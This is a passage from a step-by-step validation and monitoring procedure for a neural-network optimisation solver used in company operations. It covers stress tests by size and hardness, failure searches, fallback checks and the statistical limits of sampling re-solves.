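3. Test by size, up to somewhat beyond the largest instance expected, and report the worst cases beside the averages. Stop if the claim fails at any size the company will use.
4. Test by hardness. Remove vehicles or staff from past instances and measure the error rate separately for each class. Stop if the forecast for a tight day, using the upper end of each error rate's confidence interval, exceeds the number of undetected failures the company can accept.
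5. Search for failures, with a budget that is large enough to find the known weaknesses of an older version. Stop if the search finds serious errors that the checks miss on instances that could plausibly occur. If the developer retrains the network, run a new search, not just the old cases.
6. List what the checks can't see, such as expensive but valid answers, false claims that no solution exists, and mistakes in the formal model. Give each one its own safeguard, such as a bound, a complete solver or a person's review. Stop if a costly kind of error has none.
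7. Set the fallback and test it by feeding the system deliberately bad answers and switching the network off. Stop if a bad answer gets through a check that should catch it, or if the fallback can't carry the load of a tight day.
8. Monitor use. Record each instance, the answer, the solver's version and any repair. Solve a random sample again with a classical solver, and sample the hard classes more heavily. Withdraw the network if the sample contradicts the claim, if the share of rejected answers rises sharply, or if instances move outside the tested range. After any change to the model, go back to step 3.

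For the company with 10,000 decisions a day, re-solving 1% of them takes 100 classical runs, or about 17 minutes of computing. If a month of samples contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for that month's mix of instances. That bound still allows up to ten failures a day, so the sample is more useful for detecting that a solver has become worse than for proving that it is good.
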